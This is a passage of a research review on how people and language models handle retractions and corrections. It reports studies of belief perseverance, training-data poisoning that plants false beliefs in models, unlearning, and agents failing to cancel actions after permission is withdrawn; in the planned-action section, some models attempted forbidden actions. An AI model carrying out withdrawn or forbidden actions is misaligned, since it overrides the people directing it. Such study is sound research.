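After 15 minutes of unrelated work, the students answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out of the bus. The researchers counted the answers that mentioned or implied elderly passengers, for example by calling the passengers frail. The highest possible count was 20.

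| What the students read | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Bare retraction | 4.04 |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction with the hockey team | 2.22 |

The bare retraction lowered the number of references so little that the difference could be due to chance, and adding a general warning did not significantly improve on it. The specific warning and the hockey team worked about equally well, each cutting references by more than half.

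The hockey team gives readers another way to answer the questions, since players coming from a party might struggle up an embankment because they are drunk. The correction seems to need to include the new explanation, because Johnson and Seifert found in 1999 that asking readers to think of alternatives themselves after a retraction did not help. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that researchers recommend a replacement that explains as much as the false claim and is about as complex.

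In a second experiment, 42 students received the specific warning and later learned that the passengers were a hockey team. They averaged 1.04 references to elderly people, compared with 4.64 for students who received the warning but no retraction, and 17 of the 42 made at least one. A control group that read from the start that the passengers were hockey players made none, so the remaining references show residual influence from the original information.

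It is harder to say how much influence remained in the groups that never heard about the hockey team. The right control for them would be students who had read nothing about who the passengers were, but neither experiment included such a group. Some of those students might have guessed that the passengers were old because they had trouble with the embankment.

A replacement explanation also has to be available. Investigators may know that a storage closet was empty without knowing what started the fire, and a court may exclude a piece of evidence without having anything to replace it.

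### Why warnings do worse on average

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias* reports that, across many studies, rebutting a false claim after people have heard it appears to work better than warning them beforehand. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* tested the two directly and found that both reduced people's reliance on false information, but rebutting it afterwards generally reduced it more. In the bus experiment, however, the specific warning did as well as the best correction.

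Much of this apparent conflict disappears if we separate warnings given with a retraction from warnings given in place of one. The warned students in the table had all read the retraction too. Warned students who read no retraction made 4.64 references, only slightly fewer than the 5.06 made by unwarned students in the first experiment. This comparison is rough because the students came from separate experiments, but it suggests that the warning made a retraction more effective and did little by itself. Using a forewarning in place of a correction is harder, because it has to make people doubt a claim before anyone has told them that it is false.

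The content of the warning matters too. The general warning worked significantly better than the bare retraction only among students who later remembered the retraction. Knowing only that the media make mistakes gives readers no particular reason to watch for this one, whereas the specific warning describes the mistake that they themselves are likely to make. The specific warning didn't make the students sceptical of everything, since they remembered as many true details of the story as the other groups.

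This kind of warning has to come before the false claim, but people may not know in advance that a false claim is coming. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias* reports no known study that tested whether a warning given after the claim reduces its continued influence, although researchers have tested such warnings on eyewitness memory.

### Who makes the correction

*Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) describes two studies by Guillory and Geraci. In the first (2010), people explained why they thought someone had issued a retraction. Those who suspected a cover-up relied more on the original claim. In the second (2013), people read that a politician had taken a bribe, followed by a denial. The denial worked better when it came from a trustworthy person, but the person's expertise made no difference.

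Ecker and Antonio doubted the result about expertise because the supposed experts included the politician's own campaign manager. He was closer to the events than other people but had no special skill in judging them, and he was hardly impartial. In a new experiment, Ecker and Antonio had 53 students read several news stories. In one, people blamed a mining company for killing fish in a river, and then a named man denied that the mine had polluted the water. The researchers varied who made these denials, using ratings by 80 other people to choose sources so that expertise and trustworthiness varied separately.

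The results were much the same as before. Trustworthiness mattered and expertise did not. Retractions from untrustworthy people had no effect at all.

Probability theory suggests why trustworthiness should matter. The strength of a denial as evidence is

P(denial if the claim is false) / P(denial if the claim is true)

A mine employee who would deny the pollution whether or not there was any gives a ratio of 1, so the denial should change nobody's mind, however much the employee knows about mining. If a biologist would deny the pollution 90% of the time when there was none and 10% of the time when there was some, the ratio is 9. Someone who was 80% sure of the pollution, or odds of 4 to 1, should then move to odds of 4 to 9, which is about 31%.

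By the same reasoning, expertise should also matter among honest people, because those who can't test the water will be wrong more often. The students seem to have given this too little weight. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preregistered experiment, did find that expertise helped. Corrections of scientific claims were more believable when they came from someone with expertise and integrity. That experiment measured belief and trust, whereas Ecker and Antonio mainly measured how people reasoned about the stories afterwards. A source's expertise may help people accept a correction without helping them apply it, although the difference in results could also come from the subject matter.

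Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis is harder to explain. Ecker and Antonio note that it found a significant effect for the credibility of the original source but not for that of the person making the correction. One possible reason is that most early experiments used believable correctors, such as the police, which left little variation to study. The ratio above may also explain why corrections work better when they come from whoever made the false claim, since people rarely withdraw their own true claims.

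### Repeating the claim and giving reasons

*Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) advised repeating the retraction but not the myth, because repetition could make the myth more familiar and therefore more believable. Both parts of this advice are less certain than they sounded. At least one earlier experiment had found that repeating a retraction did not help, and the eye-tracking study of invented news found that a reminder of the false claim made the correction more effective.

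*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared several recommended formats in four experiments. The format made little difference to what people believed or how they reasoned, as long as the correction contained the key ingredients. Lewandowsky, Ecker and Cook, who co-wrote the 2012 advice, took part in this study. The APA statement likewise reports that corrections worked equally well whether their tone was rude or polite, and whether they appeared to come from an algorithm or another user.

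The reasons a correction gives matter more than how it is presented. The APA statement concludes that a correction works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who co-wrote the 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking*, went further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, calling simple denials and brief explanations "largely ineffective". That overstates the case a little, since a plain correction significantly reduced participants' use of the false cause in two of Connor Desai and Reimers's four experiments with the warehouse story.

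*Debunking* also contains a puzzling result. Detailed corrections went with a larger correction effect, as expected, but they also went with more persistence of the false belief. To see how both can be true, let H be the average belief of people who only heard the claim, C the average after a correction, and N the average among people who never heard it. Then

(H − C) + (C − N) = H − N

The first term is the correction effect and the second is the persistence effect. Within a single experiment, H and N stay the same whichever correction people read. A better correction lowers C, which increases the correction effect and reduces the persistence effect by the same amount. Detail can't increase both effects unless we are comparing different experiments.

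Suppose one study uses a weak false claim and a brief correction, with N = 2, H = 5 and C = 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the correction effect is 1 and the persistence effect is 2. Another uses a persuasive claim and a detailed correction, with N = 2, H = 9 and C = 5, so the correction effect is 4 and the persistence effect is 3. Both effects are larger in the second study, even though the detailed correction removed more than half of the claim's influence and the brief one removed only a third. If researchers tended to write more detailed corrections for more persuasive claims, the puzzling result would follow even if detail helps. We can't tell from the published correlations whether they did.

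*Debunking* also found that false beliefs persisted more when people had produced their own reasons for holding them. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment by Greitemeyer (2014) in which people read about a scientific hypothesis that a study had supposedly confirmed, then learned that the study had been retracted. They still believed the hypothesis more than a control group did, apparently because they had thought of explanations for it that didn't depend on the study. A retraction that reports only that the data were bad doesn't address those explanations.

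### How soon, and for how long?

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective after a delay, but Johnson and Seifert found little difference between an immediate correction and a later one. Johnson and Seifert's later correction came only six messages after the immediate one, in a story that people read in one sitting, so their result provides little evidence about delays of days or years.

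Chan and colleagues recommend retracting scientific papers promptly, though they say they found no research confirming that this reduces a paper's later influence. Their main example is a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* that linked a childhood vaccine to autism. The journal took twelve years to retract it. In a 2015 American poll, 6% of respondents said that vaccines cause autism, and more than half were unsure. An earlier retraction might have helped by giving journalists a clear signal that the finding was unsupported. But prominent people also kept promoting the claim, so we can't tell from this example how much the delay mattered. When an investigation is slow, a journal can publish an expression of concern in the meantime.

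Even effective corrections can wear off within a week, according to First Draft's *The psychology of misinformation*, and people may remember a claim but forget the correction. The bus experiment tested students after only 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how long a warning or a replacement explanation keeps working.

### Do corrections work for scientific claims?

The dispute over Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis is about their decision to average correction and persistence together. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) quote the combined effect as d = 0.11 (95% CI −0.04 to 0.26), from 245 effects in 75 studies. The preprint of their comment gives the earlier figure of 0.19, from 205 effects in 74 studies. Neither figure differs significantly from zero.

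Such an average depends partly on how often researchers measured each effect. If c is the correction effect, p is the persistence effect and w is the share of comparisons that measure correction, the combined effect is roughly

w · c − (1 − w) · p

Suppose that c is 0.4 and p is 0.2 in every study. The combined effect is 0.10 if half of the comparisons measure correction, 0.25 if three-quarters do, and −0.05 if only a quarter do. The corrections are equally good in all three cases, but they seem to help in the first two and backfire in the third because the researchers chose different comparison groups.

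Chan and Albarracín reply that they never claimed corrections do nothing. They use "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it, and they mainly wanted to find out when corrections work better. Someone deciding whether to issue a correction still needs c on its own.

Their figure for c, 0.39, has a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a c of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who read a correction end up believing the claim less than the average person who didn't read one. If the correction had no effect, the share would be 50%. With the lower of the two estimates in *Debunking*, 1.14, the share would be about 87%. Even 0.39 may be too high, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which a correction failed.

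*Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* (Hu, Lu and Yang, 2025) reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced the main results. Some additional checks gave different results from the original, and they suggest that publication bias is lower than it had seemed. The replication can't settle the dispute, because Butler and colleagues object to the choice of what to average rather than the arithmetic.

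The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, a co-author of the critique, both signed the October 2025 APA statement, which says that debunking reduces false beliefs but does not eliminate them.

### Accepting a correction and still using the claim

In the second bus experiment, the researchers asked 17 students whether they had believed the correction. The ten who believed it made an average of 1.30 references to elderly passengers, and the seven who doubted it made 1.29. These groups are very small, and O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) later suggested that only people who disbelieve a retraction keep using the false claim. Ecker and Antonio found that people who believed a retraction relied less on the original claim, but that it still influenced them substantially even when they rated the retraction as highly credible.

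Remembering the correction isn't enough either. Of the 42 students who were given the warning and told about the hockey team, 37 remembered the retraction, and those 37 still averaged 0.84 references to the retracted information.

Some remedies help only with memory or awareness. Chan and colleagues recommend attaching a retraction permanently to the original article, so that anyone who finds the article also finds the retraction. This could help in cases like the following one. Other papers cited a retracted paper on a protein from body fat 776 times after its retraction, about three times as often as before. Attaching the retraction would not help a reader who knows about it but can't work out which other beliefs depended on the paper.

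People may also stop using a claim in one judgement but not in another. Schul and Manzury (1990) asked people acting as jurors to ignore inadmissible testimony. The jurors disregarded it when deciding whether the defendant was guilty, but it still affected how aggressive they thought the defendant was.

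## Do language models handle retractions as people do?

Some language models, like some people, identify information as out of date and then use it anyway. Results differ sharply between models, and also depend on whether the false claim is in the model's input or in its weights.

### Corrections in the text a model reads

A model with both a claim and its correction in its context can read both whenever it answers, so it can't have forgotten either one. It may still fail to connect them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 long chat histories in which a later message makes an earlier one outdated without explicitly correcting it. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, reports a broken leg.

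The researchers asked each model three separate questions about each history. The first was whether the old information still holds. The second was worded as if it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third, such as a request for this week's commuting plan, mentions neither message, but its answer depends on the change. In the table, a change is direct if it concerns the same subject as the old message, such as a move to another city, and indirect if it concerns something else, such as the broken leg.

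| Model | Change | Recognises it | Rejects the false assumption | Uses it unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | Direct | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | Indirect | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Direct | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Indirect | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Indirect | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini's results look most like those of people who remember a retraction but ignore it. When the change was direct, Gemini recognised it in 92% of cases and used it in 71%, so in at least 21% of cases it recognised the change without using it. GPT-5.4 more often failed to recognise the change. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. STALE is also harder than an ordinary retraction, because nobody tells the model that the old information is wrong.

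Models often answer wrongly even when the memory system finds the newer message. LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions with a false assumption, but the answer was wrong in 99% of those cases. Chao and colleagues built a memory system that decides which old records are outdated as soon as a new message arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The model then rejected at least 75% of the false assumptions, but it used the changes unprompted in only 32% of direct cases and 43% of indirect ones.

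#### Keeping an answer after the evidence changes

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (*DERELAB*, 2026) tested how models handle explicit updates, using invented words so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Suppose a model reads that kitylus normally float and that Deraw is a kitylu, and concludes that Deraw floats. It then reads that Deraw is an exception. The researchers compared how often models were right when new evidence supported their previous answer and when it defeated that answer.

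On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when the evidence supported its earlier answer and 3.5% of the time when the evidence defeated it. A model that always repeated its last answer would score 100% and 0%, so GPT-5.1 may simply have kept its answer, without any special resistance to contrary evidence.

Two other models often classified the new evidence correctly but failed to revise their answers to match. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

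The gap between supporting and defeating evidence varied by model and task. It was only 9 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 67 points to 1 when the model wrote out extended reasoning first. GPT-5-mini showed no gap when the questions concerned properties passed down through categories.

Even the recognition of defeating updates depended on the order of the questions. The researchers normally asked for the new answer first and the effect of the evidence second. When they reversed the order, the share of defeating updates that Gemma-4-31B labelled correctly fell from 97% to 26%.

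*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models sometimes retract their own wrong answers but usually do not, even when they have the knowledge to correct them. When the researchers altered the models' activations to weaken their internal belief in an answer, the models tended to add facts that could help check it, such as a person's birthplace, instead of stopping. The study left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to reject an answer.

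#### Corrections from other agents

In a team of agents, a correction may come from another agent. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them answers from six simulated colleagues and asked again. When the colleagues were split, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. The table compares this split with cases where all six agreed.

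| Model | Right answers abandoned: split → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

On average, wrong colleagues raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while right colleagues raised the rate of helpful ones by 19. The title makes a stronger claim than the results for each model support. Qwen followed unanimous colleagues almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Its increase in corrections looks smaller because the split group already favoured the right answer. In Mistral, corrections rose more than harmful changes did. Qu et al. also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely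 to be harder.

Asking the models to reconsider made them less likely to change their answers, whether or not the colleagues were right. Harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when all the colleagues were wrong, but helpful changes also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when all were right. The colleagues gave no reasons for their answers, so the experiment tests the effect of agreement. A retraction that explains what was wrong might work better.

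#### Telling a model to discount what it said before

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate from hospital records the chance that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At each time point after the first, the model made one estimate from the current records alone and another with its previous assessment added to the context. Including the previous assessment made the estimate less accurate in 46.2% of cases and more accurate in 30.3%.

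The researchers kept the medical evidence the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate they gave the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% increased the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points.

Warning the model that the earlier assessment might be inaccurate or outdated reduced the assessment's pull by only 1.31 percentage points. The warning also raised by 3.95 points the share of estimates that were less accurate than the model's estimate without the earlier assessment. Instructing the model to start with the current evidence reduced the pull by 1.41 points but did not significantly improve accuracy.

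A warning like this doesn't identify which assessments are wrong, so the model may discount a good one. In the bus experiment, too, a general warning about the media added little to a retraction. But Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator, so its results may not apply to a model that is good at the task. Seven other models also became less accurate on average when given their previous assessments, but Zeng and Zhang tested the warnings only on Qwen3-8B.

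#### Withdrawing planned actions

A retraction sometimes requires an agent to cancel a planned action. Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, tested whether models do this, using 350 invented scenarios. In each one, the model has a list of planned actions and the conditions each depends on, such as a valid safety certificate or permission to send a document. Then a condition fails, or someone withdraws a permission or gives an order to stop. The model should cancel the affected actions and continue with the rest.

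Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have. These are small, older open models, and the study did not test leading models, so the result doesn't describe them. The low withdrawal rate also makes Qwen2.5-7B's behavior look riskier than it was, because that model often asked to verify something or declined to act when the rules called for withdrawal. It attempted a forbidden action in 31% to 50% of scenarios, compared with 78% to 95% for the other two.

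Training Qwen2.5-3B on examples of the task raised its share of correct withdrawals to between 63% and 86%. But a version trained on simpler examples wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had independent support.

### Retractions in the training data

If a model learned about a scientific paper in training, its context may not mention that the journal later retracted the paper. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) studied 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

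The researchers also asked ChatGPT repeatedly whether each of 61 claims from the retracted papers was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time. Some of those answers may have been right, because a claim can be true even if the paper supporting it was unsound. But at least one was wrong, because the claim had been shown to be false more than ten years earlier.

We can't tell from these results whether the model lacked information about the retractions or failed to use it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models, without internet access, whether articles had been retracted. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. In a test on eight journals, about 0.1% or fewer of their answers described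 a valid paper as retracted.

The models had learned something about the retractions. All three recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when by chance they would have shared less than one. But they often gave false reasons for the retraction, and for papers they missed, they often replied that the text in front of them didn't mention a retraction. They seem to fail mainly because they never learned of the retraction or can't connect it to the paper. They resemble a scientist who has read a paper but not its retraction notice, whereas readers of the warehouse story mostly remembered the correction.

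#### Retracting a claim that training has planted

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false claims in language models, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to an obviously wrong law of gravity. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

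The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly lowered its belief in the planted claims. The same message worked much better when the false claim had come from an instruction instead of training.

The message was a weak retraction because it didn't identify the false claim. But the trained models also kept most of their false beliefs when another model pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate. They often defended those beliefs with details from the invented documents. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Even then, the model trained on the false law of gravity could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text, but used it to solve physics problems.

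In a test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not remove the planted beliefs either, although it had almost closed the model's gap in DERELAB. A plausible reason is that in DERELAB the model could reread the correction as it reasoned, whereas in this test its reasoning relied on the weights that training had changed.

The apparent credibility of the invented documents made little difference. Replacing the people and institutions in them with well-known or fictional ones, or removing them altogether, did not noticeably change how much the model believed the claims. Corrections work less well on people when the false claim came from a credible source.

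### Do the remedies for people work on models?

For people, a retraction works better when it comes with another explanation, as with the hockey team in the bus experiment. The nearest equivalent for a trained model is teaching it the true answer as well as removing the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu separately tested leaving out a false claim and replacing it, using models that had learned false capitals. Training the models further on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the false answers. In one experiment, the number of prompts that Qwen models completed with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers.

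But in the card game, the correction did not repair decisions in the Qwen models that had learned false statements in place of true ones. The correction itself seems to have contributed to the problem. The researchers compared its effect on game accuracy with that of the same amount of training on unrelated text. By this measure, the effect was 27 to 72 percentage points worse in poisoned models than in clean ones, depending on the run. Telling readers about the hockey team, by contrast, reduced their use of the false claim in their reasoning.

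A replacement also has to correct the part of the claim that produces the false answers. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu separately tested the two errors in the Australian bushfire story, which had the wrong number (183 instead of 24) and the wrong wording (arson arrests instead of charges). Models trained on the correct number with the false wording still wrote about arson arrests in 58.3% of answers, compared with 66.7% when both were false. Models trained on the correct wording never did, whichever number the passages gave.

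Warnings are harder to adapt to models. Labelling a training document as false resembles the specific warning in the bus experiment, but Slocum and colleagues found that models still came to believe a claim more after training on documents marked as false. Having the model pretend during training prevented this. Pretending may work because training can then account for the false text with less change to what the model treats as true.

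A related risk is that the model ties what it learns to the wording of the warning, as Clarke and colleagues' model did with the instruction to care only about passing. Ordinary tests could then miss unwanted behaviour that returns when a user writes something similar to the warning or instruction used in training.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model that behaves like a person may do so for a different reason, especially if its training data describes the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted a famous study by Solomon Asch, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. Everyone else in the room worked for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer, and the real participants went along with them about a third of the time.

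When the prompt presented Asch's experiment as an ordinary group task, the open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group. When the prompt said that the task was a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials. In some of those answers, it stated the correct line but then chose the group's. With unfamiliar strings of symbols instead of lines, it followed the group in 39.2% of trials. Two Llama models almost never followed the group, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

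The 83.3% alone is not enough to conclude that gpt-oss-120B gives in to social pressure as people do. The model may have been reproducing a published result from its training data, or treating the name of the experiment as an instruction to conform. A test that used the warehouse fire story could have the same problem, since psychologists have been publishing about it for decades.

Bose also found that gpt-oss-120B ignored a suggested number when the question concerned a real quantity it had information about, but relied on the number almost completely when the quantity was invented. That may be sensible, since the model had nothing else to use. Qwen3-8B's reliance on earlier clinical assessments might be partly sensible too, since it was poor at judging the medical evidence and wasn't told that the earlier figures were arbitrary. Zeng and Zhang warn against interpreting their result as human-like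 anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears.

Chao and colleagues offer some evidence about what happens inside models when they fail to update. They examined how strongly two Qwen3.5 models drew on each part of the chat history. The models connected the new message only weakly to the old one. When a model answered correctly, it tended to have drawn more on the new message than on the old one while processing the question. This suggests that the models choose between the two messages when they answer, rather than reconciling them earlier. However, the link with correct answers is only a correlation, and nobody has shown that people's continued reliance on retracted claims works the same way.

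A model's result can also change far more easily than a person's. Extended reasoning alone reduced Qwen3-32B's gap in DERELAB from 67 points to 1, so a finding about one model may not apply even to the same model with different settings.

The biggest practical difference is that a person can't delete a memory or go back to a time before hearing a claim. Johnson and Seifert could measure a claim's residual influence only by comparing different groups of students, which gives group averages but can't show what any one student would have written without the claim. With a model, researchers can run the same question with and without the claim, as Zeng and Zhang did for each patient. Researchers can also give identical copies of a misled model different corrections and compare the results.

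An operator can restart a model without the false claim in its context, whereas a judge can only tell jurors to disregard inadmissible testimony. Restarting removes the claim's influence provided that nothing else in the context came from it. If the claim is in the weights, the equivalent is to train the model again without it.

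## Which repairs have removed influence, and what do they cost?

Retraining a model without the bad data is the most dependable way to undo what the model learned from it, but this can cost as much as the original training. Engineers can repair a system for less by redoing only the parts the component affected, but they have to know which parts those are. They can prepare for this by training parts of a model separately, or by recording what each of an agent's conclusions is based on.

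### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper form of retraining called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). It works like this:

1. Divide the training data into shards, so that each example is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without letting the models share anything they learn.
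3. Put every question to all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an example, delete it from its shard and retrain that shard's model.

Each model also trains in stages, starting with one slice of its shard, and the engineers save its weights before adding each new slice. If the bad example is in the last slice, they only have to repeat the last stage. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) classifies this as exact unlearning, like full retraining, because the engineers retrain every model that used the deleted example.

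Bourtoule and colleagues assume that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. With ten equal shards, removing poison from one of them then costs a tenth of full retraining, and removing poison from all ten costs as much as full retraining. If an attacker's k examples land in S shards at random, the average share of the training that engineers have to repeat is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With ten shards, removing one poisoned example would require repeating 10% of the training on average, removing ten would require 65%, and removing fifty would require 99.5%. With a thousand shards, removing fifty would require repeating only about 5%, but each model would learn from a thousandth of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), sharding doesn't reduce accuracy on simple tasks, but on complex ones it has to be combined with methods such as transfer learning, where training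 starts from a model already trained on other data. Any poison in that other data would reach every shard's model.

Sharding doesn't help investigators find the poison, so any they miss still affects the retrained models, as it does with full retraining. Approximate unlearning methods avoid retraining but usually leave some of the poison's effect.

### When the component has shaped later data

Retraining is a complete repair only if the rest of the data would have been the same without the compromised component. Suppose poisoned examples make a spam filter discard genuine messages from one company, and engineers train the next filter on the messages that got through. If they later delete the poisoned examples and retrain, the training data will still lack the discarded messages, which it would have included if the first filter had not been poisoned.

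*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) shows that deletion requests can cause the same problem. In its simplest example, the model is just the sum of the numbers in a database. People look at the published sum, then delete all the negative numbers if it is negative and all the positive ones otherwise.

| | If the database contains −1 | If it contains 1 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
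| Published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Numbers that people delete | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Sum after exact retraining | 2 | −2 |

Someone who knows how people react can tell from the final sum whether the database once contained −1 or 1, even though that number is gone and the retraining was perfect. In a realistic case, researchers might show that a model reveals private information about members of a minority group, and many of them might then request deletion. Someone could infer from the small number of members left in the data that a deleted person belonged to the group.

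Gupta and colleagues had already defined adaptive unlearning, a stricter standard under which the result must match retraining even when requests depend on earlier models. Chourasia and Shah prove that meeting this standard doesn't guarantee deletion either. They construct a method that matches retraining exactly, yet by the tenth edit an attacker who sees a single later model can identify the deleted record with a probability of at least 99%.

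Their remedy is to limit how much a published model can reveal about any single record, by adding random noise during training. People then can't react strongly to a record, because its effect on the model is small. Suppose ε₁ limits what remains of a deleted record when nobody reacts to the models, and ε₂ limits what each model reveals about a record still in the data. If people's requests depend on p published models, the total limit is

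ε₁ + p · ε₂

For example, if ε₁ is 0.1, ε₂ is 0.2 and people respond to five models, the limit is 1.1, most of which comes from their responses. The noise makes models less accurate. The guarantee also weakens as the number of bad records grows, so it would give less protection against an attacker who planted hundreds of records.

Chourasia and Shah also warn about unlearning methods that store intermediate results to speed up later deletions. Such a method can pass the test for each published model while each model still leaks a little about the deleted record, until an observer can work out the whole record. The weights that SISA saves between stages could cause this problem if engineers kept any saved after the bad example entered training.

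### Recording what each conclusion rests on

An agent's written conclusions are easier to repair than weights if someone recorded the reasons for them. Jon Doyle (1979) and Johan de Kleer (1986) developed methods for this called truth maintenance. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACMI*, Doyle's system relabels a conclusion when its justification loses support, while de Kleer's tracks the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds.

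In de Kleer's approach, every conclusion has one or more support sets, each enough on its own to justify it. When a source turns out to be bad, the software removes every set that contains it, and any conclusion with no sets left no longer holds.

The agent that buys pumps can serve as an example. X is the forged message about a failed safety test, and Y is the regulator's recall notice. From these, the agent has drawn three conclusions:

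- Z: do not buy these pumps. Either X or Y is enough.
- V: the manufacturer hid a failed test. This needs X.
- W: end the contract with the manufacturer. This needs both Z and V.

To find the support sets for W, the software combines each of Z's sets with V's only set. This gives {X} and {X, Y}. Since X alone is enough, the software keeps only {X}.

| Item | Support sets | After X is gone | After Y is gone too |
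|---|---|---|---|
| X | {X} | Gone | Gone |
| Y | {Y} | Stays | Gone |
| Z | {X}, {Y} | Stays, because of Y | Falls |
| V | {X} | Falls | Falls |
| W | {X} | Falls | Falls |

Deleting only X would have left the agent planning to end the contract because of a forgery, and deleting everything that traces back to X would have removed Z. With support sets, the software avoids both mistakes without having to reason about the pumps again.

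The main drawback is the number of sets of sources to store. A conclusion that needs ten premises, each with two independent sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets that can support it. If the software stores only some of them, it may delete a conclusion that an unstored set still supports.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) studied the related problem of contraction, which is how to give up a belief while changing as little else as possible. Their method finds the largest sets of existing beliefs from which the unwanted one no longer follows, then keeps only the beliefs shared by the best of these sets. Logic alone doesn't determine which sets are best. To stop believing that Beth is Ada's mother, for instance, someone could give up either the belief that Carl is Ada's father or the belief that Carl and Beth are married. Contraction always removes the unwanted belief, whereas removing a bad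 source may leave a conclusion in place, as with Z.

### Receipts for conclusions that a model wrote

A language model doesn't automatically record its reasons. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested whether a model can supply them itself in a form that software can use when a source turns out to be bad.

Claude Sonnet read 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which journals had really retracted, and built a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relationships between them. The graph contained 24,381 artifacts of four kinds:

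- 2,784 claims taken directly from the abstracts;
- 165 merges, each a decision that different names refer to the same thing;
- 21,373 relationships that software derived from the claims and merges using fixed rules;
- 59 summaries of groups of related items.

Choudhary tried removing everything from the retracted papers and, separately, every statement that used a type of relationship judged unsound. A query counted as contaminated if its top ten search results included an artifact that should no longer be accepted.

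Existing software of this kind deletes only claims taken directly from the bad source. That reduced the share of contaminated queries from 32.2% to 28.0% after the retractions, but left it at 36.8% after the removal of the unsound relationship, because the harm in that case came from derived relationships and summaries.

#### Why not build the graph again?

Two graphs that the model built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 artifacts, counting those that appeared in only one of them. They had no summaries in common. A graph built without the retracted papers differed from the first graph in only 6,248 artifacts. Comparing an old graph with a new one therefore can't show which changes are due to the retractions.

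A graph rebuilt from the 239 remaining abstracts meets the standard for removing influence, because a never-exposed system might have produced it. If that is the only aim, Choudhary goes too far in concluding that rebuilding is no repair for a model that writes partly at random. But rebuilding replaces much sound material along with the bad, and anything that relied on the old graph would have to change too.

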